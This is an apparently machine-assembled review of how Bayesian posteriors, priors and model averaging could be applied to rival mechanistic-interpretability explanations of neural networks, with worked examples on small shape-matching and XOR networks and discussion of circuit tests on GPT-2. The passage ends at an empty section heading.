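# Bayesian posteriors and model averaging over mechanistic explanations of a neural network

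## Rival explanations of one network, and what Bayes' rule needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, done by examining and changing the numbers inside it. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. Its activations, the intermediate values it computes, differ from input to input. Developers design the training process but not the computation the network learns, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and then test them.

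Often more than one hypothesis passes the tests, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found incompatible explanations of the same behaviour even in toy networks. An analyst can keep all the candidates by giving each a probability, updating the probabilities on experimental results, and averaging the candidates' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Statisticians have done this with ordinary models for decades, and Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, proposed it for explanations of neural networks. Very few studies have done it for neural networks.

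### Circuits and algorithm hypotheses

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a subgraph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which information flows between them. Most current work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Their main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position.

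The induction circuit is a well-known example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a transformer with this circuit predicts C. The circuit consists of two attention heads and the link between them. The first head copies information about each symbol to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. The later head uses that information to find what followed B last time.

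An algorithm hypothesis is a claim about which step-by-step computation the network carries out and where the network holds the variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the matching of an algorithm's variables to groups of activations an alignment. Without an alignment, only inputs and outputs can be tested. Algorithm and circuit explanations also tend to have different aims. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) contrasts attempts to recover a network's full algorithm with circuit analyses, which isolate the part responsible for one behaviour.

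Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False if they match in only one. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The researchers set the weights of a small network manually to implement this algorithm. In the first hidden layer, neurons 1 to 4 encode whether the first pair matches, and neurons 5 to 8 encode whether the second pair does.

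### Ablations and interchange interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal values during a run, made to see what happens to the output. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by putting another value in its place. Barez and colleagues define the measured effect as a difference between two runs:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the component's value replaced)

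Here M is a score of the output, such as how strongly the network favours the right answer over a wrong one. The result depends on the replacement value, and there are three common choices.

Suppose the input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, for which the right answer is False, and an analyst wants to remove neurons 5 to 8.

- **Zero ablation** sets all four neurons to 0. This is simple, but zero need not be neutral. In the hand-built network these neurons register the difference between the two shapes, so a matching pair gives zeros, and the "removal" has the same effect as asserting a match.
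- **Mean ablation** uses the neurons' average values over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, since zero generally has no special meaning. The average may still be a state that no real input produces.
- **Resample ablation** copies in the values that the same neurons took on a different input. Those are at least values the network really produces.

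Resampling also lets the analyst choose what to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that, when a language model completes "The Colosseum is in", copying activations from "The Louvre is in" can find the components that deal with the landmark. Copying them from the Italian version of the sentence finds the components that track the language. Such an ablation gives evidence about a difference between two inputs, so a component that treats both alike will look irrelevant.

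An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap but tests a specific prediction. The analyst runs the network on a base input, replaces some internal value with the one computed on a source input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm hypothesis predicts. For example, the answer is False for both the base input above and the source input square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. The analyst copies the values of neurons 5 to 8 from the source run into the base run. If these neurons encode whether the second pair matches, the patched run combines "first pair matches" from the base with "second pair matches" from the source, so the output should flip to True, and it does.

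Geiger and colleagues checked every such swap. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two verdicts, and 531,441 combinations when the two verdicts come from separate sources. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. For trained networks, agreement is usually partial. The standard score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

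That score is one measure of faithfulness, or how closely a circuit or algorithm reproduces the full network's behaviour under a stated test. For circuits, Barez and colleagues report that researchers usually want both necessity (ablating the circuit damages the behaviour) and sufficiency (the circuit still produces the behaviour when everything outside it gets replacement values). A circuit can be sufficient but fail the necessity test. If either of two components can produce the behaviour on its own, ablating only one of them changes nothing, so that component appears unnecessary even if the network uses it.

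### Bayes' rule for candidate explanations

Write e for a candidate explanation and T for the intervention data. Bayes' rule is then

p(e|T) ∝ p(T|e) p(e)

The prior p(e) is the probability the analyst gives to e before seeing the data. The likelihood p(T|e) is the probability of the observed results if e is right. Their product, rescaled so that the candidates' values add up to 1, is the posterior p(e|T). The rescaling assumes that exactly one candidate on the list is right, but some explanations are compatible. For example, "These two heads produce the behaviour" and "the network copies what followed last time" can both be true, so probability should not be divided between them as if they were alternatives.

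An analyst who receives the shape network without its blueprint might consider three accounts of neurons 5 to 8: they hold the verdict on the second pair, the verdict on the first pair, or nothing that the output depends on. The analyst gives the accounts equal priors and assumes that the right account predicts each swap correctly 95% of the time and that a wrong prediction comes true 5% of the time.

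The swap just described changes the output to True. Both "verdict" accounts predict this, because neither the source's first pair nor the base's second pair matches. The source pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle is a better choice, because only the second-pair account then predicts True. The network does output True with this source.

| Neurons 5 to 8 hold | Prior | After the first swap | After both swaps |
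|---|---|---|---|
| the verdict on the second pair | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| the verdict on the first pair | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| nothing the output depends on | 0.33 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |

After one swap, the analyst knows that the neurons matter but not which verdict they hold. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point about interventions in general in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, arguing that an effect on the output can fit several accounts of what the component does, so researchers need experiments for which those accounts predict different results. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes a laboratory robot called Adam that did this in yeast genetics. It chose experiments to distinguish between its hypotheses, then revised their probabilities.

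A credible set is a set of candidates whose posterior probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, normally the smallest such set. The 90% credible set contains both verdict accounts after the first swap and only the correct one after the second.

A fourth account causes more trouble. Perhaps neurons 5 to 8 hold the two shapes of the second pair, and the network compares them later. Copying the shapes across leads to the same output as copying the verdict, for every base and every source. The analyst therefore cannot tell these two accounts apart by swapping the whole group, however many swaps they run. This is non-identifiability, meaning that the permitted data cannot single out one candidate explanation. The ratio between the two posteriors stays equal to the ratio between the priors. Another experiment, such as swapping only part of the group, might distinguish the two accounts.

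### Predicting with the whole set

Model averaging predicts a new result y with all the candidates at once:

p(y|T) = Σ p(y|e) p(e|T)

The sum runs over the candidates. After the first swap in the example, the averaged probability that the second swap gives True is 0.49. An analyst who broke the tie by picking one candidate would have said 0.95 or 0.05, depending on the pick. This kind of over-confidence is why Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, object to the usual practice in statistics of selecting one model and proceeding as if it had generated the data. Fragoso and Louzada (2015), reviewing later work, add that averaged predictions have lower risk than a single model's under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

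The practical gain from model averaging can be small. In a comment published with the 1999 tutorial, the statistician David Draper revisited its example of liver patients sorted by risk. Of the patients that averaging put in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 72% of those put there by the single most probable model. The standard errors were 5 and 6 percentage points, so Draper considered this weak evidence that averaging did better.

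Averaging also covers only the explanations that someone has listed. *BayesBlend* (2024) states the assumption that the candidates and the data contain all there is to learn about model uncertainty. If no candidate is true, or the assumed error model is wrong, the analysis is misspecified. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) advises against classical averaging when the true model is missing, because the method still comes to favour one model strongly.

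### A known network and an uncertain analyst

A neural network has none of the noisy instruments or hidden causes that probability has to cover in most of science. Every weight is open to inspection, and the same input with the same intervention gives the same output. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's internals with perfect precision, and they leave probability out of their theory. Researchers can still be uncertain about which description of this fixed object is correct. The posterior expresses that ignorance, much as someone might assign a 10% probability to a large number being prime before checking.

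This makes the likelihood hard to choose. Taken literally, an algorithm hypothesis gives each result a probability of 1 or 0, so a single failed prediction eliminates it. That would rule out almost every useful explanation of a trained network, since explanations simplify. The analyst therefore allows for error, like the 5% above. That figure describes how rough an explanation may be and still count as right, not noise in the network. Repeating an identical experiment adds no information, so new evidence has to come from new inputs or new interventions.

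Turning a faithfulness score into a likelihood requires assumptions about the errors, such as whether they are independent, and these can change the result enormously. Suppose two algorithm hypotheses face 1,000 swaps, and one fails on 50 while the other fails on 60. Their interchange intervention accuracies are 95% and 94%, which most researchers would call a tie. If the analyst treats the failures as independent and keeps the 5% error rate, each extra failure divides the odds by 19, and ten of them give odds of about six trillion to one. But the failures probably aren't independent. If all ten come from one neglected component, they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

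Bayesian neural networks use the same vocabulary for a different problem. Their posterior is a distribution over weights given the training data, and their predictions average over many networks. Explanations vary because the networks do. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports an image classifier of this type whose explanations for one picture of trousers, maps of the pixels that mattered, fell into seven clusters. A posterior over explanations concerns a single network with known weights, and explanations of that one network can still disagree. More training data would reduce uncertainty about weights, but only better experiments on the finished network, or better reasons for the prior, can reduce uncertainty about explanations.

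Probabilities should be calibrated, whatever their source, so that claims given probability p turn out true in about a fraction p of cases. Draper checked this for a regression that predicts body fat from 13 other measurements. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time on the data used for fitting and 86% of the time, give or take 3 points, on data held back. He could check this because the body fat had been measured, but nobody has an equivalent measurement of a trained network's mechanism, except where researchers planted the mechanism themselves.

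Published figures differ in how closely they follow Bayes' rule. A true posterior is a stated prior multiplied by a stated likelihood, rescaled over the whole list of candidates. An approximation estimates that posterior by sampling or with a simplified formula. A stand-in only resembles a posterior, as with inclusion frequency, the share of repeated circuit searches that select a given component. It looks like the probability that the component belongs to the circuit, but it is calculated without a prior or a likelihood.

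Anyone who assigns a probability to a circuit or an algorithm needs to state the prior and justify it by more than a preference for small circuits. They also need to specify the likelihood that determines how much an intervention result supports one candidate over another. Finally, they need to check whether the posterior is calibrated, so that explanations given 90% probability turn out to be right about nine times in ten.

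## The 2025 proposal to put probabilities on explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for how many it tested. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has a similar problem, since its methods also find plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing.

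Their demonstration uses BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to classify text. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, could also predict the sentiment to some extent. These results are possible because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can pick up information about the words. They don't show that the network has learned to compute sentiment.

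### Comparing with random networks

The simplest safeguard is to apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then score how well each explanation fits. For a probe the score could be accuracy, and for a circuit it could be faithfulness. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, with 20 random copies. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a finding reaches the usual 5% level only if the trained network beats every copy. When the probes predicted sentiment in 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer reached the 5% level. When the probes predicted parts of speech, the middle layers reached it. The sentiment result is only weak evidence that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, because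 a single copy that does well by chance is enough to make a layer fail, and the trained network's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers.

Méloux and colleagues consider this test very easy to pass. Two incompatible circuits can both beat every random network, in which case the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### How to define the best explanation

They trace the deeper problem to non-identifiability. To make that precise, they treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, which they call causal queries. One query about the shape network would be: what is the output on this base input if neurons 5 to 8 take their values from that source input? Write C for the network together with the inputs under study, and q(C) for the true answer to query q. The researcher then makes three choices:

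- μ, a probability distribution over queries, which sets what the explanation has to get right and how much each kind of question counts
- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as all the subgraphs of the network
- D, a measure of the error between two answers

Each explanation e in E gives its own answer to a query, S_e(q). Its risk is its average error:

L(e) = 𝔼[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

Here 𝔼 means the average over queries drawn from μ. The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

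Suppose that, for the shape network, μ covers only swaps of the whole group of neurons, and D is 0 when two outputs match and 1 when they differ. The risk is then 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy. The accounts "verdict on the second pair" and "its two shapes", which give the same results under these swaps, both have a risk of 0, so the task is not identifiable. It may become identifiable if μ also covers swaps of part of the group. A researcher can make a task more identifiable by using more varied queries or by narrowing E, but varied queries take more runs, and a narrower E may leave out every good explanation.

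The choice of μ also affects how good an explanation looks, and anyone who reports a single faithfulness score has made this choice, whether or not they mention it. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) took a network that classifies handwritten digits and cut one layer from 512 units to 256, keeping the units whose activations varied most. He then swapped activations between images in both networks and checked whether the networks still chose the same digit. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

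Méloux and colleagues accept that different purposes call for different choices of μ, E and D, so they don't think a network has one correct explanation. But once someone has fixed those choices, the network determines which explanation is best.

### The Bayesian version

The Bayesian proposal takes up one paragraph in a discussion of future work. The researcher assigns a prior to the explanations in E, then updates it on the data with Bayes' rule. The prior might favour sparse or modular explanations, or draw on related studies.

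If several explanations are equivalent, the posterior stays spread across them, and the credible set stays large. Queries that distinguish between explanations concentrate the posterior on fewer of them, so the researcher can choose the next query to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

Méloux and colleagues name the kinds of preference a prior could express, but they don't choose a prior, write down a likelihood, or compute a posterior, even an approximate one. They call the wider framework tentative.

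The error measure D can't simply replace the likelihood, because that would again require assumptions about the errors, including how much scatter to expect in the results. This scatter can be large. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the measured causal effect of a single component varies a lot between inputs, and that methods for finding circuits amplify this variance.

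It is also unclear what the probability would refer to. Most of the paper treats an explanation as a useful simplification, which researchers judge by its risk. The likelihood, however, treats the explanation as if it had generated the data, when the network did. "This circuit has a 90% probability" could mean that the circuit is probably how the network works, or only that it probably has the lowest risk in E. The second claim is much easier to check, because more queries give a better estimate of every candidate's risk. In the shape network, a researcher could run all the swaps and know the risks exactly. Most people would want the first claim, but running more of the same queries may never settle it.

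The data also can't shift the odds between equivalent explanations, so the posterior stays spread over them only if the prior was. If a prior halves the probability of a circuit for every extra connection, a circuit with 20 connections is 1,024 times as probable as an equally faithful one with 30, however many experiments the researcher runs. A reader who saw only the posterior might think the experiments had produced this difference.

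One way to avoid this is to leave the probabilities out. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to report the whole set of hypotheses that their experiments can't tell apart. They compare these hypotheses to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal which is which, but a magnet will. Reporting the set requires no prior and makes clear what the experiments did not settle, but it gives no way to choose a prediction when the hypotheses lead to different predictions about a new case.

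### Tests on six published circuits

Hypothesis tests are an older alternative that requires neither a prior nor a list of rival explanations. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed a test for each of three properties that an ideal circuit would have.

The first property is that the circuit preserves the behaviour. Shi and colleagues ran the circuit and the full network on the same inputs and counted how often each outscored the other. If the two are equivalent, each should outscore the other about half the time. The circuit fails the test if the data show that its share of wins is below 40% or above 60%.

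An ideal circuit also contains everything relevant to the task. To test this, the researchers knocked out the circuit and ran the rest of the network. If the circuit is ideal, the scores of the remainder should be statistically independent of the full network's scores.

Finally, an ideal circuit has no unnecessary connections. To estimate how much damage removing a useless connection does, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these were useless, and measured the damage from removing a connection from one of them. A real connection counts as unnecessary if the data show that removing it does not do more damage than at least 90% of these random removals.

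Two of the six circuits are planted mechanisms, which a program called Tracr compiled into transformers. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of a sequence that is the letter x. The remaining four come from trained networks. The induction circuit and a circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation (docstrings) are from small transformers, and the other two are from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Its indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its greater-than circuit completes "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

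| Circuit | Behaviour preserved | Behaviour localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits are a useful check on the tests because their right answers are known. The passes still deserve some caution. A circuit passes each test unless the data show that it is not ideal, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests miss a real fault.

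They also ran more lenient tests that compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole network. Knocking out any of the four trained circuits did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. These circuits therefore contain something important, even though they fall short of the ideal.

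However, for both GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire network did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers substituted activations from a similar sentence, but not when they set activations to zero. This is a flaw in the damage measure, and a likelihood based on that measure would also depend on the type of ablation.

The minimality results also show the problem of equivalent explanations. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. At least two versions of the greater-than circuit therefore fit about equally well. The minimality test selects the smaller one because it defines an ideal circuit as one without unnecessary parts. A Bayesian would need a prior that favours small circuits to get the same answer.

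Tests can reject every candidate, but a posterior can't, because its probabilities must add up to 1. If an analyst listed only the published indirect-object circuit and some small random ones, the published circuit would probably get nearly all the probability, even though it fails all three ideal tests. When two circuits pass, though, the tests don't show which is more probable. A p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that a circuit has a 5% chance of being right or wrong, and an analyst can't use it as a weight for averaging predictions. It seems sensible to test the candidates first, and to compute a posterior only if some are good enough to be worth comparing.

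### Related work in 2026

Papers from 2026 by Asiaee, Joshi and colleagues, and a group of statisticians take up parts of this programme. All discuss how to draw firmer conclusions from interventions, but none computes a posterior over explanations.

Asiaee calculates a confidence sequence for a faithfulness score. This is a series of intervals, one for each stage of data collection. In his experiments, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. Researchers can therefore check the results as they come in and stop when they have seen enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

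He applied this to five versions of the indirect-object circuit, with between 3 and 13 attention heads. He ran GPT-2 small on an altered sentence, copied in the circuit's activations from the original sentence, and measured how much of the original behaviour came back. The estimates ranged from 96% to 97%. With the more efficient of his two methods, he needed between 102 and 118 samples to certify that each version restored at least 90%. The copied activations already include the results of whatever earlier heads computed, which helps explain why three heads were enough.

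These scores are precise, but they barely help in choosing between the five circuits. Asiaee acknowledges that his method estimates a chosen score reliably but doesn't establish whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

A researcher choosing informative queries may concentrate on those where an explanation seems likely to fail, but the average error over those queries no longer estimates the risk under μ. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to oversampled queries. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased but can require more samples. For the digit network with 256 units, certifying 90% agreement took 131 samples with targeted sampling and 64 without. Targeting was more useful for finding failures.

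The suggestion closest to the Bayesian proposal comes from statistics. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) recommend adapting Bayesian structure learning to data from activations and ablations in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems in their field. Structure learning infers a graph of which variables influence which, and the Bayesian version gives probabilities to the possible graphs. They list it as one option among several, including sparse regression, and don't specify a prior or a likelihood. The method would need some changes because in most sciences the graph is unknown, whereas a transformer's wiring is fully known and the uncertainty is about which connections matter for a particular behaviour.

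## Choosing priors: small networks whose explanations can all be listed

Computing a posterior requires a complete list of candidate explanations, which nobody can write down for most networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux, Portet, Maniu and Peyrard, avoided this problem by using multilayer perceptrons small enough to check every candidate. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. They counted the explanations that passed the tests and did not compute even an approximate posterior, but their results show how much one would depend on the prior.

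The search for explanations ran in two directions. Circuit-first search meant looking for parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour, then working out what each part computes. Algorithm-first search meant starting from algorithms that solve the task, then looking for groups of activations that could hold their variables.

Both searches produced more than one answer. One found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. The other found several algorithms that aligned with the same network, and several places in the network where a single algorithm aligned.

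### Seven perfect circuits in a four-unit network

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. XOR, or "exclusive or", is a Boolean function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Call the inputs a and b, write 1 for true and 0 for false, and set the weights so that four hidden units take these values:

| a, b | Unit 1: a or b | Unit 2: not both | Unit 3: a without b | Unit 4: b without a |
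|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output unit adds the first two values and twice the last two, and the network outputs "true" if the total is above 1.5. The totals for the four inputs are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the network computes XOR.

Units 1 and 2 can do this without the others. If an analyst zero-ablates units 3 and 4, the totals become 1, 2, 2 and 1, and every answer is still right. Units 3 and 4 also work alone, with totals of 0, 2, 2 and 0. The two circuits share no units and suggest different algorithms. The first checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The second checks for a without b, or b without a.

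There are 16 ways to choose which hidden units to keep, and 7 of them still give XOR: the two pairs above, all four sets of three, and the whole layer.

One circuit can also have more than one interpretation. An analyst who treats 0 as the signal in units 1 and 2 will conclude that unit 1 detects "both false", unit 2 detects "both true", and the output is true when neither holds. The location of a value can be ambiguous too. If a network computes a value in one layer and copies it unchanged to the next, an interchange intervention gives the same result in either layer.

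Larger networks can have more perfect circuits. The number of possible sets of units doubles with each added unit, so a network with 30 hidden units has more than a billion. Adding one idle unit to the XOR network increases the number of perfect circuits from 7 to 14 without changing what the network computes. Training should also matter, since it determines how many idle or redundant parts a network has.

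A stricter test also requires that knocking out a circuit destroy the behaviour. This shortens the list but still leaves five circuits. Both pairs fail, because either can produce the behaviour when the other is knocked out, but the four sets of three and the whole layer pass.

Non-uniqueness also occurs beyond toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found alternative neuron groups in pre-trained language models, more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

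### When the data can't move the odds

Suppose an exhaustive search of another network finds ten perfect circuits. Nine of them implement an algorithm X, and the tenth implements a different algorithm, Y. Assume that exactly one of the ten is right. The analyst again assumes that the right account predicts each result correctly 95% of the time. All ten circuits have predicted all n results so far, so each has a likelihood of 0.95ⁿ. The posterior odds are

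p(X|T) / p(Y|T) = [p(T|X) / p(T|Y)] × [p(X) / p(Y)] = p(X) / p(Y)

The likelihoods cancel whether n is 10 or 10 million, as they did for the tied accounts of the shape network.

Three reasonable-looking priors then give different answers. A uniform prior over circuits gives each circuit 0.1, so X gets 0.9. A uniform prior over algorithms gives X and Y 0.5 each. A description-length prior makes an algorithm's probability proportional to 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits needed to write it down. If Y is two bits shorter than X, it is four times as probable, so Y gets 0.8.

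These differences also affect predictions. Suppose X predicts that a new swap will change the output and Y predicts that it won't. The third column of the table gives the averaged probability of a change. The last two columns give the posterior probability of Y if the output doesn't change, and if a second, independent experiment of this kind also favours Y.

| Prior | X, Y before the swap | Averaged probability of a change | Y after one result | Y after two results |
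|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over circuits | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Uniform over algorithms | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| Description length | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

These are true posteriors, though for an invented case. Before the new experiment, three analysts with identical data but different priors would put the chance of a change at 86%, 50% and 23%. After two informative results, they would nearly agree. The prior therefore matters most when the permitted experiments can't separate the candidates. Méloux, Portet, Maniu and Peyrard found that this is common even when researchers can check every candidate.

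If an experiment can distinguish between tied explanations, an analyst should probably run it and not spend long on the prior. For any explanations that remain tied, the analyst should say where the prior came from and show how the answer changes under a different one.

### Uniform, sparse, short or modular

Which explanations a uniform prior favours depends on what it is uniform over. In the ten-circuit example, X's nine circuits might share the same core and differ only in which idle units they include. Giving each circuit equal probability would then favour X because of units that do nothing. Giving each algorithm equal probability avoids this, but an analyst can still raise X's total from 0.5 to 0.67 by splitting it into two variants, each with the same probability as Y.

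Sparse priors favour circuits with fewer parts. This has a good argument behind it when the extra parts are idle, because a circuit is supposed to contain only the components that produce the behaviour. The argument fails when the extra parts are redundant but active. Seven circuits preserve the XOR network's behaviour. If the prior halves for each additional unit, each pair gets a probability of 0.24, each set of three gets 0.12, and the whole layer gets 0.06. But all four units push the output towards the right answer, so the whole layer is the only complete account of what the network does. A uniform prior over the seven circuits would give it 0.14.

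Knocking out each circuit in turn would expose the error here, because both pairs would fail. A researcher who ran only the first test and trusted the sparse prior would favour the two circuits that the second test eliminates.

Description length is more flexible than a count of parts, since a single rule can describe 20 similar connections. A prior over descriptions of every length must also give most long ones very low probability, because there are 2ⁿ binary strings of n bits and the total cannot exceed 1. But this is almost no reason to favour one particular algorithm over another whose description is two bits longer.

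Length also depends on the language. The two XOR algorithms can be written as

- (a OR b) AND (a NAND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

where NAND means "not both". Charge two bits for each operator, which is enough to distinguish four operators, and ignore the inputs, since both formulas mention them four times. The first formula has three operators and the second has five, so the first is four bits shorter and 16 times as probable. Now replace NAND in the language with BUT NOT. The formulas become

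- (a OR b) BUT NOT (a AND b)
- (a BUT NOT b) OR (b BUT NOT a)

Both now have three operators, so they are equally probable. Swapping one word in the analyst's vocabulary changed the odds from 16:1 to 1:1, although the network is the same.

The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a constant, whatever the program computes. Theorists usually cite this result in reply to concerns that the choice is arbitrary, and it is reassuring when the candidates differ by thousands of bits. For small algorithms, however, the constant can easily be larger than the difference in length between candidates.

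A modular prior favours explanations made of separable parts with few connections between them. It is appealing partly because researchers can test such parts one at a time. Evidence from the weights might also support it. Before running any interventions, an analyst can check the weights for clusters of strongly connected units, and if the network splits into clusters, an explanation with the same divisions seems more plausible. A network without such clusters gives no reason to prefer a modular explanation, so the same bonus isn't justified for every network. If the clusters are used to set the prior, the analyst shouldn't count them again in the likelihood.

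The most convincing reason for any of these preferences would be evidence of which algorithms training usually produces. Researchers could train many similar networks, identify the algorithm each one learned, and use the frequencies as a prior. This is most feasible for small arithmetic tasks.

### Is simplicity evidence or a convenience?

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether simpler theories are more likely to be true or just easier to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) bring this debate to neural networks in *Evaluating Explanations*. They list properties of good explanations, which they call explanatory virtues, and hold that these make an explanation more likely to be true. Some of the virtues are explicitly Bayesian, such as the prior and accuracy (their name for the likelihood). They don't compute a posterior for any network.

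They list simplicity separately from the prior, and describe three ways to measure it:

- parsimony, the number of entities in the explanation
- conciseness, its description length in bits
- Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it

These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which one suits interpretability. This is a serious obstacle to using simplicity as a prior. If simplicity indicates truth, it should matter a great deal which kind does. An analyst with three measures can also break a tie by choosing the one that gives the answer they like.

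Ayonrinde and Jaburi's best example involves sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge these autoencoders by how few features are active at once, a form of parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead discouraged unwanted splitting of features, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the explanation unique.

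These are real gains, but the uniqueness came from changing the scoring rule, while the activations stayed the same. A rule that always selects one explanation helps researchers agree on what to report, but that explanation could still be wrong.

Another of their virtues has a neat Bayesian interpretation. An explanation E is "hard to vary" if no small edit to it improves the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

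Here Acc(E) is the accuracy and k(E) is the complexity. If the prior is proportional to 2^(−k) and the logarithm is in base 2, the score equals the logarithm of the posterior, apart from a constant. A hard-to-vary explanation is therefore a local peak of the posterior under a simplicity prior. It has a higher posterior than any explanation close to it, but a very different explanation could have an equally high one, so X and Y might both be hard to vary.

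The case for simplicity as evidence is strongest against explanations that people have patched to fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of conspiracy theories, which tend to account for many odd facts but need a lot of special pleading to do so. An explanation of a neural network can have the same fault if the researcher adds an exception each time an intervention gives an unexpected result. It fits past results because of the exceptions, so it is likely to do badly on new ones. A researcher can check for this by holding back some interventions and testing the finished explanation on them.

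The XOR circuits are different. Nobody patched them, they all fit perfectly, and the longer ones include units that really contribute.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a "straightforward explanation", which records every step the network computes for a given input. It is correct in every detail, but they reject it mainly because it is far too complex. A description-length prior would also give it almost no probability. Since the explanation is true, that low probability can only reflect how useful it is, and a reader would learn little from it.

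A defender of simplicity could answer that the full record and a short explanation can both be true, so they don't seem to be rivals. But many pairs of circuits aren't rivals either. In the XOR network, "units 1 and 2 compute XOR" and "units 3 and 4 compute XOR" are both true.

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that researchers adopt theoretical assumptions either because these are good inductive priors or because the resulting structures will be easier for people to understand. Only the first is a reason to raise an explanation's probability. An analyst with the second motive can calculate the posterior without a bonus for simplicity, so that it still reflects how plausible each explanation is, and then present the simplest of the explanations with high posterior probability.

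The same paper argues that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. The argument adapts a familiar defence of scientific realism: if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, its success would be a miracle unless it were roughly true. If this is right, a posterior over explanations describes uncertainty about what the ur-explanation is.

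But a unique target doesn't help an analyst choose between tied candidates, because the miracle argument supports X and Y equally when they have been equally successful. The paper's demanding standard of faithfulness does help, because it requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. In the XOR network, only the account with all four units matches the whole hidden layer, so it ranks first under this standard even though the sparse prior ranked it last.

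### Living with several explanations, or merging them

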